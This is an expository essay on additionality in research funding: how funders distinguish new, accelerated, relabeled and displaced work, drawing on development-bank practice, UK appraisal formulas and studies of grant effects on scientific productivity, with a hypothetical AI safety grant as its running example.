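# Additionality in Research Funding: Telling New Work from Accelerated, Relabeled and Displaced Work

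## What additionality means and where the idea comes from

Additionality is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. Development banks have used the idea since the 1950s to check that commercial lenders would not have made the same loans, and economists use it to judge public subsidies for company research. It applies equally to a foundation that funds research, which can list the work it paid for but also has to know what the researchers would have done without the grant to tell what difference its money made.

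In an invented example from AI safety, a foundation publishes a funding call (a public invitation to apply for grants on topics it has named) for research on detecting deception by language models. A university laboratory receives $400,000 for two years. By the end of the grant it has published five papers on the subject, and the foundation lists all five among its results. At least four different histories could have led to that list.

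Perhaps the laboratory had no plan to study deception and no other money for it. It used the grant to hire two researchers, who wrote papers that nobody would otherwise have written in those years. This is *new work*, research that without the grant would not have happened within the period considered.

The laboratory may instead have planned to run the project even without the foundation's money. If it would otherwise have waited a year for a government grant, the papers are *accelerated work*. If it would have started on time but with one researcher instead of two, the larger project is *scaled-up work*.

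The laboratory may instead have already been writing these papers under the heading of "robustness", and changed only the titles and introductions after reading the funding call. In that case the papers are *relabeled work*, research that would have gone ahead anyway and now carries the funder's description.

Finally, the two researchers may have left a project on the security of AI systems, which then stopped. In that case, the grant led to the papers on deception but prevented the security research that they would have done. The lost research is *displaced work*. A grant can also displace other money. If a second foundation was about to support the laboratory and withdrew when it heard of the award, that is *funder displacement*.

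One grant can do all of these things at once, which is why the bookkeeping needs a few more terms. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had the foundation not made the grant. *Gross output* is all the work the grant paid for, before anyone subtracts the counterfactual: here, five papers. *Deadweight* is the part of it that the laboratory would have produced anyway, at the same time and on the same scale. If three of the five papers were deadweight, two remain. If the security project would have yielded one paper, the net gain is one paper out of the five on the foundation's list. (Papers that the grant only brought forward need separate treatment, since they differ from the counterfactual in their date and not in their existence.)

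The subtraction is easy with both numbers, but the foundation can count only the five papers, not the three in the counterfactual. In *Additionality*, a survey of development banks' practice, Kilpatrick (2020) calls the counterfactual "conjecture, not fact", and every definition of additionality has that weakness.

### The development banks' version

A multilateral development bank is a lender that several governments own jointly to finance development. When it lends to a private company, the company might have been able to borrow the money commercially. In that case, the public loan has added nothing to the project and may only have given the company's owners cheaper credit. Kilpatrick traces the first use of the concept of additionality to the late 1950s and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business. The founding agreements of the five banks in his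 survey all contain a version of the rule that the bank should not lend where finance is available elsewhere on reasonable terms. Some versions are stricter than others. The International Finance Corporation "shall not" provide such finance, while the Asian Development Bank need only "pay due regard" to the alternatives.

That is a rule against doing harm. The banks did not agree until 2012 on a principle that also requires a positive contribution. On April 21 of that year, their heads endorsed five principles for work with private companies, drafted by a group that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) chaired. Additionality is the first principle in the EBRD's *Multilateral Development Bank Principles to Support Sustainable Private Sector Operations* (2012). A bank's support should make a contribution "beyond what is available, or that is otherwise absent from the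 market", and it should not crowd out the private sector by replacing private money that would have come anyway. According to the document, such a contribution often delivers finance the market does not provide, a sharing of risk, better project design, better development outcomes, and higher environmental, social and governance standards.

The banks continued to interpret the principle differently, and in 2017 the G7 finance ministers asked them for a common approach. The resulting framework by the Multilateral Development Banks (2018) kept the 2012 wording and added detail. A bank is additional when its contribution makes a project happen, makes it happen much faster than it otherwise would, or improves its design or development impact. The first two cases correspond to new and accelerated work, though the banks do not specify how many months count as "much" faster. The third is *value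 additionality*, an improvement the funder makes to a project that would have gone ahead without it. The banks also count loans larger than the market offers as a form of additional finance.

The framework divides these contributions into financial and non-financial ones. Financial contributions include loans that run longer than local banks will offer, and loans in local currency where companies can otherwise borrow only in dollars. Non-financial contributions include technical advice, help in meeting environmental standards, and the reassurance that a bank with close ties to governments gives to nervous investors. A research funder can make similar non-financial contributions, such as requiring a laboratory to release its code or introducing two groups that did not know of each other's work.

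The banks also treat additionality as a threshold condition, so staff consider a project's financial viability, strategic relevance and expected results only if it is additional. (A funder could instead give partial credit for partial additionality.) The banks separate additionality from development impact as well. Kilpatrick defines additionality as the bank's effect on the project, and impact as the project's effect on society. A bank may introduce a financial instrument that no one else would have offered and find that hardly anyone uses it. Or a project may coincide with a large fall in pollution that a new tax caused. The same distinction applies to research. A foundation can be the sole reason that an unread paper exists, or it can share the credit for an influential paper that would have been published anyway.

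### Offering something rare and causing something new

Under the banks' wording, a loan can count as additional even if the investment would have gone ahead without it, and this matters a good deal for research funders. Suppose a development bank lends to a shoe factory for fifteen years in a country where commercial banks lend for seven. The loan is plainly beyond what the market offers, but the owners might have built the same factory with a seven-year loan and a tighter budget.

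Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel (2021) use the causal meaning in *The Elusive Quest for Additionality*. In its simplest form, this means that a development bank is additional when it makes an investment happen that would not have happened otherwise. They express this as a coefficient, β, the rise in a country's total investment for each extra dollar that development banks invest there. If a bank invests $10 million and total investment rises by $10 million, β is 1 and the bank has displaced nothing. If total investment does not change, β is 0 and the bank has only replaced private investors. A β above 1 means that the bank's money drew in other money. Carter et al. doubt that anyone can estimate β reliably.

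They also criticize how the banks report the private money they "mobilize". Under the reporting method they examine, a development bank that leads a group of lenders gets credit for everything the private lenders contributed, as though none of them would have lent otherwise. They call such methods exercises not so much in assessing additionality "as in asserting it". This is a fair criticism of the reporting method. The 2018 framework is somewhat better because it accepts evidence that bears on cause, including a company's failed attempts to raise private money and proof that private investors made their participation conditional on the bank's. The banks also accept a comparison of loan terms, which shows only that the product was unusual.

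A research funder can make the same mistake by inferring that research exists because of its grants when all it knows is that no other foundation supports the topic. A professor with a permanent salary may well study an unfunded topic anyway, with a doctoral student whose stipend comes from somewhere else.

### How far the banks' definitions still differ

Kilpatrick compared six institutions in detail and found no single consistent definition of additionality, even after sixty years of use. Most of the banks focus on inputs, meaning what the bank itself brings to the project. He compares them with the British Treasury, whose guide to appraising public spending focuses on outcomes and requires "a real increase in social value" that would not otherwise have occurred. The Global Environment Facility also focuses on outcomes. It mainly gives grants, which makes it the closest of the six to a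 research foundation. It measures a project's benefits against what would have happened without its involvement, and it includes effects that spread beyond the project.

Two funders could report opposite results for the same grant, each correctly, because they use different definitions of additionality. Suppose a foundation pays for a set of tests for dangerous behavior in AI models, no one else would have paid for it, and no developer ever runs the tests. The grant is fully additional under an input definition but not additional at all under the Treasury's, because social value did not rise.

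There is also disagreement over whose additionality to measure. The African Development Bank assesses the contribution of all the development institutions in a project together, reasoning that its own share may be small and hard to isolate. If three co-funders each claimed the whole project, it would be counted three times. According to the European Evaluation Society, speakers at a March 2026 panel of the banks' evaluators questioned whether it makes sense to isolate one institution's effect on one transaction when several institutions act in sequence. They wanted to assess the institutions' combined effect as well, while keeping each bank accountable for its own projects. A working group is now revising how the banks' evaluators treat additionality.

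The EBRD's *Additionality as a Catalyst for Change* (2025), a synthesis of 86 evaluations from across the development banks, provides the fullest recent evidence. It still finds problems in how the banks define, apply and demonstrate additionality, and often finds too little documentation to support claims about individual projects. Because the material comes largely from the banks' own evaluation offices, its criticisms are more credible than its praise.

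The synthesis also finds that additionality tends to be highest when a bank enters a market and to fade as private finance arrives. Early projects in countries such as Poland and Greece were additional, but the case that later ones were additional weakened as private capital deepened. The case stayed strong in Uzbekistan, where markets remained thin. Repeat loans to the same client need a fresh justification for the same reason. A funder's additionality can therefore change over time. A foundation that was the only source of money for a research topic five years ago may be one of several today, so its earlier record is weak evidence that its next grant will be additional.

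### The innovation-policy version

Economists broadly agree that firms invest less in research than would be good for society, because others learn from a firm's discoveries and the firm cannot keep all of the benefit. Governments subsidize company research to make up this shortfall, but a subsidy helps only if it leads to more research. If a firm takes the public money and cuts its own spending by the same amount, the shortfall is unchanged.

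Evaluators first looked for additionality in the inputs and outputs of research. *Capturing Behavioural Change* (den Hertog, 2018), a paper for the European Commission, gives the standard definitions. *Input additionality* is the extra effort, usually more of its own money, that a firm puts into research because of public support. *Output additionality* is the extra patents, products, or sales of new products that result from that support. In a university, input additionality would be a doctoral position that a department adds from its own budget because it won a safety grant. Output additionality would be a public dataset of deceptive model behavior that the laboratory would not have built without the grant.

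Output additionality is harder to establish than input additionality, and spending is a reliable proxy for results only under certain assumptions. Den Hertog, drawing on the OECD's work, lists three: a clear link between research inputs and outputs, constant returns to scale, and no difference in kind between what public and private money produce. None of these has to hold. A second $400,000 may buy far less than the first, or may buy riskier research than the laboratory would have attempted with its own money.

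Buisseret, Cameron and Georghiou (1995), in *What difference does it make?*, argued that it was too narrow to ask only whether public support stimulates new research in large firms or pays for what they would have done anyway. They wanted evaluators to ask also how support changes the way a firm behaves, which became known as *behavioral additionality*. For example, a laboratory might begin to publish its failed experiments under the terms of a grant and still do so three years after the money has run out. They also wanted evaluators of large firms to consider the whole portfolio of projects and the firm's technology strategy, because a company with forty projects can offer the government one that it had already decided to run.

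The idea spread quickly among public agencies. IWT (2012), the regional innovation agency in Flanders, described what happened in a project between funding and results as close to a "black box" for the older methods, and asked whether its funding changed how companies conducted their research. The OECD had by then coordinated a multinational effort to measure such changes. Its *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* (2006) aimed to find out how public money affects the conduct and direction of research as well as its amount. Direction matters a great deal to a safety funder, whose whole purpose may be to move researchers from one question to another without changing the total amount of research.

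As the term "behavioral additionality" spread, its meaning broadened. One classification that den Hertog reproduces applies it to projects that start earlier than planned, run faster or are more ambitious, and also to a greater willingness to collaborate. That mixes changes to a project with changes to the people who carry it out. The effect of bringing a study forward by a year may shrink once the original date has passed, while a new habit of working with outside critics can improve every later study. It is therefore clearer to call the project changes accelerated or scaled-up work and to keep "behavioral" for changes that last.

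Lasting change was central to the stricter definitions. The one that den Hertog credits to Buisseret and colleagues requires a persistent change in behavior attributable exclusively to the policy. Gök and Edler (2012), in *The use of behavioural additionality evaluation in innovation policy making*, kept the requirement of persistence but dropped "exclusively", which was sensible because hardly any habit has a single cause.

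Evaluators did not follow either definition closely. In *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy*, Gök found at least four meanings in the scholarly literature: an extension of input additionality, a temporary change in how a firm does research, a persistent change in how it does research, and a change in the firm's general conduct. He then read 33 evaluation reports closely and again found at least four meanings. These only partly matched the scholars' meanings, and none dominated. Gök and Edler examined a larger set of 171 evaluations and concluded that the concept was widely used but needed a better theory and much better methods.

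Gök's sharpest complaint is that evaluators looked inside the firm but still treated the activities they found there as black boxes. To judge whether a grant had improved collaboration, they counted the money spent on it or the number of partners, and never looked at how people worked together. He proposed studying how organizational routines, a firm's settled ways of doing things, arise and change. That is perhaps too demanding for a small foundation, but it suggests a modest standard that any funder can apply. Anyone who claims behavioral additionality should name the routine that changed and say whether the change lasted after the grant ended.

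### What changes when the recipient is a researcher

Both versions of the idea developed around companies, whose counterfactual is easier to think about because they seek a return. In Carter and colleagues' model, private investors finance every project whose expected return exceeds some minimum. Anyone who knew that minimum and a project's expected return could say what would have happened without the development bank. Carter and colleagues contrast this with aid donors and governments, who can define their own spending opportunities and who balance many social, economic and political objectives. It is much harder to construct a credible counterfactual for them.

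Academic and nonprofit research is on the difficult side of that contrast. A study of deception in language models has no expected profit from which to judge whether someone else would have paid for it. The alternatives to the grant include another foundation, a government research council, the university's own funds, a job in a company, or evenings and weekends. Each funder has its own priorities, and the researcher has preferences too. The banks' rule against crowding out is also harder to apply. Development banks avoid displacing private lenders because their owners want private lending to grow. When one safety foundation displaces another, the displaced foundation still has its money, and the result depends on what it funds instead.

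Research also differs in what it produces. Two shoe factories make twice as many shoes as one, but a second discovery of the same result adds much less than the first, though it may still add confidence that the result is right. The counterfactual for a research grant therefore has to include what people who never applied for it would have done. A paper can be entirely new work for the laboratory that wrote it but only accelerated work for the field, because a group elsewhere would have reached the same result eighteen months later.

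New Zealand's government applied this vocabulary to public research in its National Science Challenges, eleven large programs that each address a problem of national importance. It set them up to generate additional research and impact. Davenport (2017), writing in *Additionality* as director of one of the Challenges, explains how the three types of additionality apply. Output additionality applies fairly directly, as more, better or earlier results. For behavioral additionality, she points to new ways for researchers to work with industry and Māori leaders. She also cites an older subsidy scheme for New Zealand businesses, whose greatest benefit came from the application form. Firms had to write what amounted to a business plan to be eligible, and although they complained bitterly, the habit of planning served them well afterwards.

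Input additionality is harder to apply to universities than to companies. For a company it means spending more of its own money on research, but a university group seldom has much of its own money to add. Davenport therefore looks for co-funding, contributions in kind, and "increased alignment and cross-fertilisation" with research that other programs already fund. Co-funding is a reasonable substitute if the money would not have gone to research anyway. Alignment is riskier, because researchers can align an existing project with a national Challenge either by changing what they do or by changing how they describe it. The ministry's performance framework has the same weakness. Under it, a Challenge demonstrates additionality when it funds a coherent set of projects instead of disparate ones, but an able administrator could assemble a coherent set from projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

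Davenport wrote before her program's mid-term review, so her essay is evidence of what the organizers hoped for and not of what they achieved. Its most useful part is a formula:

$$A = I_{in} - I_{rc}$$

Here $A$ is additionality, $I_{in}$ is the impact of the intervention, and $I_{rc}$ is the impact of a reference case. In New Zealand the reference case was the ministry's ordinary way of funding research rather than no funding. So if a Challenge pays for a project that the ordinary process would have funded just as well, the project's additionality is zero by this formula, even though it would never have begun without public money.

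## How to state what would have happened without the grant

In the New Zealand example, a comparison with no public funding would have changed the result from zero to full additionality. So before a funder can call work new, accelerated or displaced, it has to decide whose work to compare, up to what date, and what to assume in place of the grant. If evaluators don't state these choices, they can disagree about a grant even when they agree on all the facts.

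### The unit

The unit of comparison can be the project, the researcher, the field or all research. Suppose again that a laboratory staffs its study of deception by hiring a researcher away from another AI safety project, which then stops. The study would not exist without the grant, so the grant is fully additional at the project level. The researcher would have worked on AI safety anyway, so the grant changed only her topic. The field gained one study, lost another, and has no more research time than before.

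A grant can also add a project other than the one it funds. If the laboratory was ready to pay for the study from its own reserves, the grant adds nothing to the study. But the laboratory may then spend those reserves on a second safety project that it could not otherwise have afforded, and that project does not appear on the foundation's list.

British housing officials face the same problem when they choose the area over which to count homes. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) gives the example of an old waterfront mill site. With public support, the site would provide 50 homes. Without it, a private developer would probably convert the best of the mill buildings into 20, so the support adds 30 homes at the site. But new homes there lead builders to put up fewer elsewhere in the target area. The guide sets this loss at 30% of the new homes, with or without the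 support, which leaves 35 homes against 14. Across the target area, the same scheme therefore adds 21 homes.

Displacement can cancel all of a program's additional output when it is measured over a wide enough area. Evaluators of City Challenge, an English regeneration program, estimated that its housing projects displaced 10% of their output within the program's own area, 38% across the district, 84% across the county and 100% across the region. The Homes and Communities Agency attributes the high figures to the program's purpose, which was mainly to redistribute activity rather than remove major constraints on supply. A foundation that pays researchers to change topics also redistributes activity, so its additionality is likely to shrink in much the same way as the unit of analysis widens.

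The right unit depends on why the funder is spending the money. The agency advises officials to base the area on the need that justified the scheme, and to make it wide enough to include side effects on other people. A foundation that wants more research on deception can use the topic as its unit. If it wants AI to be safer, it needs to use at least the whole field, because losing a study of AI security would work against that aim. The agency also wants every adjustment to use the same area. An evaluator who counts new work across a whole topic, but looks for displaced work only inside the laboratory, will probably miss most of the displacement.

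### The horizon

Work counts as happening anyway if it would have been done without the grant by a set date, called the horizon. Without a horizon, "new work" has no definite meaning, since somebody might have done almost any study eventually. If a grant brings a study forward from 2030 to 2028, the study is new work with a 2029 horizon and accelerated work with a 2032 horizon.

A longer time horizon captures more late effects but makes the counterfactual guesswork. The British housing ministry, MHCLG, asks its analysts to balance these concerns and suggests default periods of 10, 30 or 60 years, depending on the intervention and how long any asset should last. These periods suit buildings, but nobody can say what a doctoral student in machine learning would be studying in thirty years without the grant.

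For research, a sensible horizon is the date after which the result would come too late for the funder's purpose. For a test of dangerous behavior in AI models, that might be when developers expect to release the models that need testing. If the date is uncertain, the funder can report its estimate of additionality for two horizons. If most of the work that counts as new under the shorter horizon counts as accelerated under the longer one, the grant mainly affected timing.

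### The alternative

The situation without the grant can differ from the situation before it, because conditions change over time. The Homes and Communities Agency illustrates this with an area where employment rises from 8,000 jobs to 20,000 over ten years of public support. Employment would have reached 15,000 anyway, so the support added only 5,000 of the 12,000 new jobs. If employment would instead have fallen to 5,000, the support added 15,000 jobs, which is more than the observed increase.

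The same reasoning applies to a laboratory's output. Suppose a laboratory published two papers a year on deception before a grant and five a year afterwards. If growing interest in the subject would have raised its output to four without the grant, the grant added one paper a year, not three. If the group would have broken up without the grant, the grant added all five.

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, calls the situation without the proposal "business as usual" and says this "does not mean doing nothing". People and organizations keep pursuing their aims with the budgets they have. An evaluator who cannot tell what an applicant would have done without the grant can weight the possibilities by probability. If a project of six person-years had a 60% chance of full funding from another source at the same time and a 40% chance of not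 happening without the grant, its expected additionality is 40% of six, or 2.4 person-years.

Most foundations would otherwise have given the money to somebody else, which this comparison still leaves out. The *Green Book* values goods and services at their opportunity cost, meaning the value of their next-best use. By the same reasoning, a research funder could use what the best rejected applicant would have done with the money as a second reference case.

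Comparing a grant with no grant shows whether the laboratory needed the money, which is the ordinary meaning of additionality, while comparing it with the next-best grant shows whether the foundation chose well. A grant can pass the first test easily and fail the second. *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* (Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, 2009), a study of economic development programs, notes that a project with high returns and low additionality may be better value than one with low returns and high additionality.

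### The questions in order

Once the funder has fixed the unit, the horizon and the alternative, it can ask four questions. It should ask them about each part of the project separately, because two people on the same grant might have done quite different things without it.

1. Would anyone have done this work within the horizon? If not, it is new work, and the next question to ask is number 4.
2. If so, when, on what scale and with what content? The answer identifies accelerated work, scaled-up work and value additionality.
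3. If the date, scale and content would all have been the same, did the description change? If it did, the work is relabeled. If nothing changed at all, it is ordinary deadweight.
4. What would the people and the money have done instead? The answer identifies displaced work and funder displacement.

Official definitions cover much of this list. To estimate deadweight, MHCLG asks what scale and type of development, if any, would have taken place on the site, and over what time frame. A 2023 UK government research report on housing support defines additionality as the extent to which an activity happens at all, on a larger scale, earlier, or within a particular area or target group. Neither definition includes a test for relabeling, because renaming a house does not add to the housing supply.

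The question about description comes after the one about content because researchers who change their work usually change what they call it too. Evaluators can't conclude anything from a new title until they know whether the experiments are also new.

Question 4 applies whatever the earlier answers were. Comparing a project with its own counterfactual shows whether the work is new, accelerated, scaled-up or relabeled, but displacement concerns everything outside the project. New work can therefore also displace other work, and often will, since a laboratory has to recruit its researchers from somewhere. Even pure deadweight can release money for other uses, as the example of the laboratory with reserves shows.

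### A grant of six person-years

A hypothetical grant shows how the answers combine. A foundation pays a laboratory to employ six people for one year to study deception in language models, and sets a five-year horizon.

One of the six would have done the same work in the same year and called it "robustness". Two would have done their work two years later. With the grant, each does it now and postpones a project on another subject for two years. The remaining three would not have worked on deception within the five years. Two of them give up research on other subjects, which nobody else takes over, and the third is a software engineer who takes a year's leave from a bank.

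| Person-years | What would have happened without the grant | New to the topic | New to research as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same work in the same year, under another name | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The same work two years later | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Research on other subjects | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Work outside research | 1 | 1 |
| **6 gross** | | **3** | **1** |

The gross output is 6 person-years. Subtracting the 1 relabeled year and the 2 accelerated years leaves 3 that are new to the topic. Subtracting the 2 that came from other research leaves 1 that is new to research as a whole. The foundation can truthfully report any of these numbers if it says what it is counting, but it cannot claim 6 new person-years.

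These figures depend on the time horizon, the unit of analysis and the alternative grant. With a horizon of one year, the two accelerated person-years count as new to the topic, which raises the topic's figure to 5. The figure for all research stays at 1, because two other projects are waiting during that year. If only one of the two abandoned projects was in AI safety, that field gained 2 person-years. If the foundation's second-choice grant would have brought two engineers into research for a year, the grant it made added one person-year less than the alternative would have.

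The table counts only person-years, so it does not measure the value of doing the accelerated work two years earlier or the effect of postponing the other projects.

### The British appraisal formula

British officials do this subtraction with a formula. The one in the Homes and Communities Agency's guide, with $N$ for the net additional impact, is:

$$N = G(1-L)(1-D)(1-S)M \;-\; G^{*}(1-L^{*})(1-D^{*})(1-S^{*})M^{*}$$

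$G$ is the gross impact. $L$ is *leakage*, the share that benefits people outside the target area or group. $D$ is displacement, the share offset by reduced output elsewhere in the target area. $S$ is *substitution*, which occurs when a firm swaps one activity for a similar one to get the public money, for example by hiring a jobless person while another employee loses a job. $M$ is a multiplier for further activity, such as local spending by people who gain jobs. The starred terms are the same quantities in the reference case, so the second half of the formula is deadweight. For the mill site, with no leakage, substitution or multiplier, the formula gives 50 × 0.7 − 20 × 0.7 = 21 homes.

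The government has withdrawn the Homes and Communities Agency's guide as no longer current, but the *Green Book* still defines all four deductions. MHCLG uses a shorter version for projects that add to the housing supply:

$$\text{Additionality} = (1-\text{deadweight}) \times (1-\text{displacement})$$

The long formula reduces to this when there is no leakage, substitution or multiplier, and displacement is the same in both halves. In MHCLG's example, a site for 60 homes with 20% deadweight and 11% displacement has an additionality of 71%.

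The short version also works for the six person-years. Three of the six would have happened anyway, so deadweight is 1/2. Two of the remaining three displaced other research, so displacement is 2/3. The result is 6 × (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 2/3) = 1 person-year. Displacement is a share of what remains after deadweight, so an evaluator who enters it as two of the original six will wrongly get 2.

The accelerated work had to be counted as deadweight for the figures to add up. MHCLG does much the same when it suggests 80 to 100% deadweight for schemes whose only effect is to speed up building. That is too high for research whose value depends on arriving early. The Homes and Communities Agency allows for timing by discounting, so that later results count for less.

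Deadweight is the term in the formula that carries over to research most easily. Displacement also carries over, and the agency separates two kinds. A subsidized firm can take customers from its competitors, or it can take their workers, land or capital. Research grants mostly take workers. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills collected figures from more than 280 evaluations and found average displacement of 21.5% at the sub-regional level and 29.6% at the regional level, but it measured only the loss of customers, so these averages are a poor guide for research funders. Its sub-regional estimates of deadweight averaged 39.5% but ranged from zero to 97.5%, so the average is little help in estimating deadweight for a single grant.

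Substitution is displacement within the recipient organization. For example, a laboratory substitutes when it moves a doctoral student from an unfunded project to a funded one. A research funder can count the lost project as displaced work, so it doesn't need a separate term.

Leakage is harder to apply to research grants. A town's job scheme leaks when commuters take the jobs, but a published test for deception is no less useful when a developer in another country uses it. The Homes and Communities Agency itself doubts that officials should ignore benefits to outsiders when a scheme exists to correct a market failure. The term does fit a grant program with a target group. For example, if established researchers take a third of the places in a fellowship for newcomers to AI safety, that third is leakage.

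The guide's multiplier covers wages and local purchases, which matter little to a research funder. The nearest equivalent is follow-up research by other people, and a funder should include it only if it can identify that research and show that it depended on the grant.

Under the *Green Book*, officials assessing effects on the national economy should generally assume that whoever fills a new job has left another one, so displacement of jobs is complete. By that standard even the software engineer adds nothing, because the bank has lost a year of her work. The UK government still counts a productivity gain when workers move to more productive jobs. Likewise, a research grant can be justified despite complete displacement if the new work is worth more than the work people left to do it.

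## When a grant produces research that would not have been done

A grant can produce new work by increasing the total amount of research or by changing its direction. In the example of six person-years, the software engineer added to the total, while the two researchers who gave up other subjects only changed direction. A funder that wants more research has to find people who are short of money. If it wants different research, it has to persuade people to leave subjects they know, which the best evidence suggests is expensive.

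### More research in total

Money increases research only where a lack of money was holding it back. A laboratory with a backlog of experiments and nobody to run them can use a grant to hire someone who will. A professor who already has enough students and equipment may have no time to supervise more work, in which case a grant helps only if it pays for someone else to teach her classes. Even where money is the constraint, a grant adds no research if another source would have provided the money.

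The same sum can therefore buy very different amounts of new research, depending on who receives it. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham used an economic model to compare the resources researchers have with what they would have under the best allocation of the overall budget. The two are positively correlated, but the gap is often large and hard to predict. They estimate that allocating the existing money better would raise output as much as increasing total budgets by roughly 40% under the present allocation, though this figure is only as reliable as the model. The unpredictability is the more useful finding for a foundation, which cannot assume that it will recognize the applicants for whom an extra $400,000 would matter most.

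Comparing the later publications of funded and rejected applicants can overstate how much an award adds, because reviewers try to pick the stronger applicants, who would probably have published more anyway. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) avoids this problem by using the funding rules at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH's institutes fund applications roughly in order of score until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so if the applicants' later output differs, the award is the likely reason.

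The institutes sometimes depart from the order of the scores, so the cutoff changes the chance of an award without settling it. The standard correction is to divide one jump by another:

$$\text{effect of an award} = \frac{\text{jump in later publications at the cutoff}}{\text{jump in the probability of an award at the cutoff}}$$

Suppose applicants just above the cutoff are 50 percentage points more likely to win an award than those just below it, and publish half a paper more on average. Dividing half a paper by 0.5 gives an effect of one additional paper per award. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, because it uses only the differences in funding that the cutoff explains and ignores those that reflect applicants' talent.

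Jacob and Lefgren applied this approach to every application for a standard NIH research grant from 1980 to 2000. A grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. A comparable applicant would therefore have published about 14 papers in that time without the award. An ordinary regression gave a similar estimate.

Jacob and Lefgren explain the result by competition among funders, since a researcher who loses an NIH grant finds money elsewhere. She can also revise and resubmit an application that fails in the NIH's ordinary competitions, as Myers (2020) notes in *The Elasticity of Science*. The applicants just below the cutoff were therefore not an unfunded comparison group. For this reason, the estimate doesn't show that a biomedical paper costs $1.7 million, or what would happen to medical research if the NIH closed.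 It also measures only the effect on the applicant. If the award leaves her replacement money for another scientist, it adds more to research as a whole than to her own list of papers.

The estimate is most informative about applications near the cutoff, and the effect on the highest-ranked applicants could be larger or smaller. This limitation matters little for many decisions, because a foundation considering one more grant usually wants to know about the last application it would fund rather than the best one.

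Heyard and Hottenrott (2020) found a considerably larger effect in *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, which used 20,476 project applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation from 2005 to 2019. They paired each funded researcher with an unsuccessful applicant from the same year who had similar proposal scores and whose characteristics implied a similar chance of winning. They also ran regressions that accounted for differences in researchers' underlying publication rates. Funded researchers published about one additional article in each of the three years after funding, posted more preprints, and were cited more often.

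Three extra articles in three years is far more than one extra article in five years. The difference is probably due in part to how much other funding is available. The Swiss foundation provides by far the largest share of the external research funding that universities there receive, and charities and companies play a fairly minor role. A rejected applicant can try the European Research Council, whose grants Heyard and Hottenrott took into account, but has few other options. If rejected Americans kept publishing because they found other funders, an award should matter more where other funders are scarce. Neither pair of researchers tested this across countries, so it remains an inference.

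The methods differ too. Matching removes differences that show up in an applicant's record and scores. It cannot remove ambition or good connections if reviewers responded to them in ways the data do not capture, and some of the Swiss effect may come from such qualities. The cutoff comparison is less exposed to that problem. The Swiss data also cover a later period and more disciplines, which publish at different rates. (Heyard worked for the Swiss foundation, though nothing in the method obviously favors it.)

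Estimates from other countries vary just as much. In their review of earlier work, Heyard and Hottenrott cite about one extra publication a year from public grants in Britain, about one over a fixed period for German engineering professors, and about two in Chile, where citations did not increase. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, a study of a Russian program in medicine, detected no effect. The largest estimate its author found in similar studies was six extra articles over four years, in physics. He adds that no randomized trial has tested whether grants make researchers more productive. Because the estimates range from zero to six, their average would be of little use for predicting the effect of a single grant.

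The pattern by career stage is somewhat clearer. The Swiss effect was particularly large for younger researchers and for those near the end of their careers, whose output would otherwise have fallen. Among American economists, according to the same review, National Science Foundation grants helped younger researchers publish in highly ranked journals but had no significant effect on those 5 to 15 years past their doctorates. This makes sense if established scientists can usually find another funder. These results suggest that a foundation will add more research by paying for a first independent position than by giving a well-known professor her fifth grant.

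The size of the estimate also depends on whose papers the evaluator counts. The NIH result is about 0.6 papers per million dollars. Heyard and Hottenrott report that Payne and Siow (2003) found 10 to 16 additional articles per million for whole universities. The gap partly reflects different institutions and different years' dollars, but a study of individual winners also misses papers that colleagues and students publish without the winner as an author. University totals can overstate the effect, because a university that uses its money to hire productive scientists from elsewhere will publish more even if the number of papers worldwide does not increase.

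The widest counts include everyone who works on a subject. *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides by Myers (2023), describes two such studies, both of which measure patents. In one, Azoulay and colleagues (2019) divided NIH research into areas defined by a disease and a branch of science, and looked at areas that received a windfall because of how the agency turns reviewers' scores into rankings. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by companies, and the companies did not patent less in other areas.

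Myers and Lanahan (2022) examined US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states top up these grants by between 25% and 100%, which gives certain technologies more money for reasons that have little to do with their promise. Each extra $1 million led to 2.94 additional patents worldwide, but the recipients obtained only 0.75 of these, so counting their patents alone would have captured about a quarter of the effect. Patents are a poor guide to academic research, where the useful result may be a dataset or a negative finding. Still, the study shows that a grant can add research beyond its recipients, where the funder would not think to look.

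### Research in a different direction

A scientist who moves to a new subject has to learn its literature and methods, and some of her reputation and contacts lose their value. She may need new equipment, and Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000. She may also prefer her current subject. A funder that wants her to move has to make up for all of this.

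In a simplified version of Myers's model, a scientist applies to a call if

$$qF - C(s) > V_0$$

Here $q$ is her chance of winning and $F$ is the value of the grant to her. $C(s)$ is the cost of changing her work enough to qualify. It falls as $s$, the similarity between her earlier research and the call, rises. $V_0$ is the value of her best alternative, such as applying for an ordinary grant on her own subject.

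The inequality implies that scientists who already work on a call's topic are the most likely to apply, because they need to change almost nothing about their research. The grant will therefore also change their direction least. Scientists who work further from the topic can avoid most of the effort of switching by changing only how they describe their projects. A large number of strong applications therefore does not show that a call has redirected anyone.

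Myers estimated how large $C(s)$ is in practice. Most NIH scientists propose their own topics, but the agency also issues requests for applications, which each set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a fairly narrow subject such as pediatric brain tumors. Members of Congress prompt some of these calls. Staff told Myers that they also use them to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and a director of its mental health institute said one purpose was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". An AI safety foundation hopes to do something similar with a funding call.

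To measure similarity, Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications. He used a formula that the US National Library of Medicine employs to find related articles:

$$\text{Sim}(a,b) = \sum_{j} w_{j,a}\, w_{j,b}$$

The sum runs over all topics $j$ that a document might contain, and $w_{j,a}$ is the weight of topic $j$ in document $a$. The weight rises with the number of times the document uses the topic and falls with the topic's frequency in the literature. Two documents that both often mention a rare virus therefore score much higher than two that both mention cells. Because the measure is based on words, it can count a change in a scientist's vocabulary as a change in her research.

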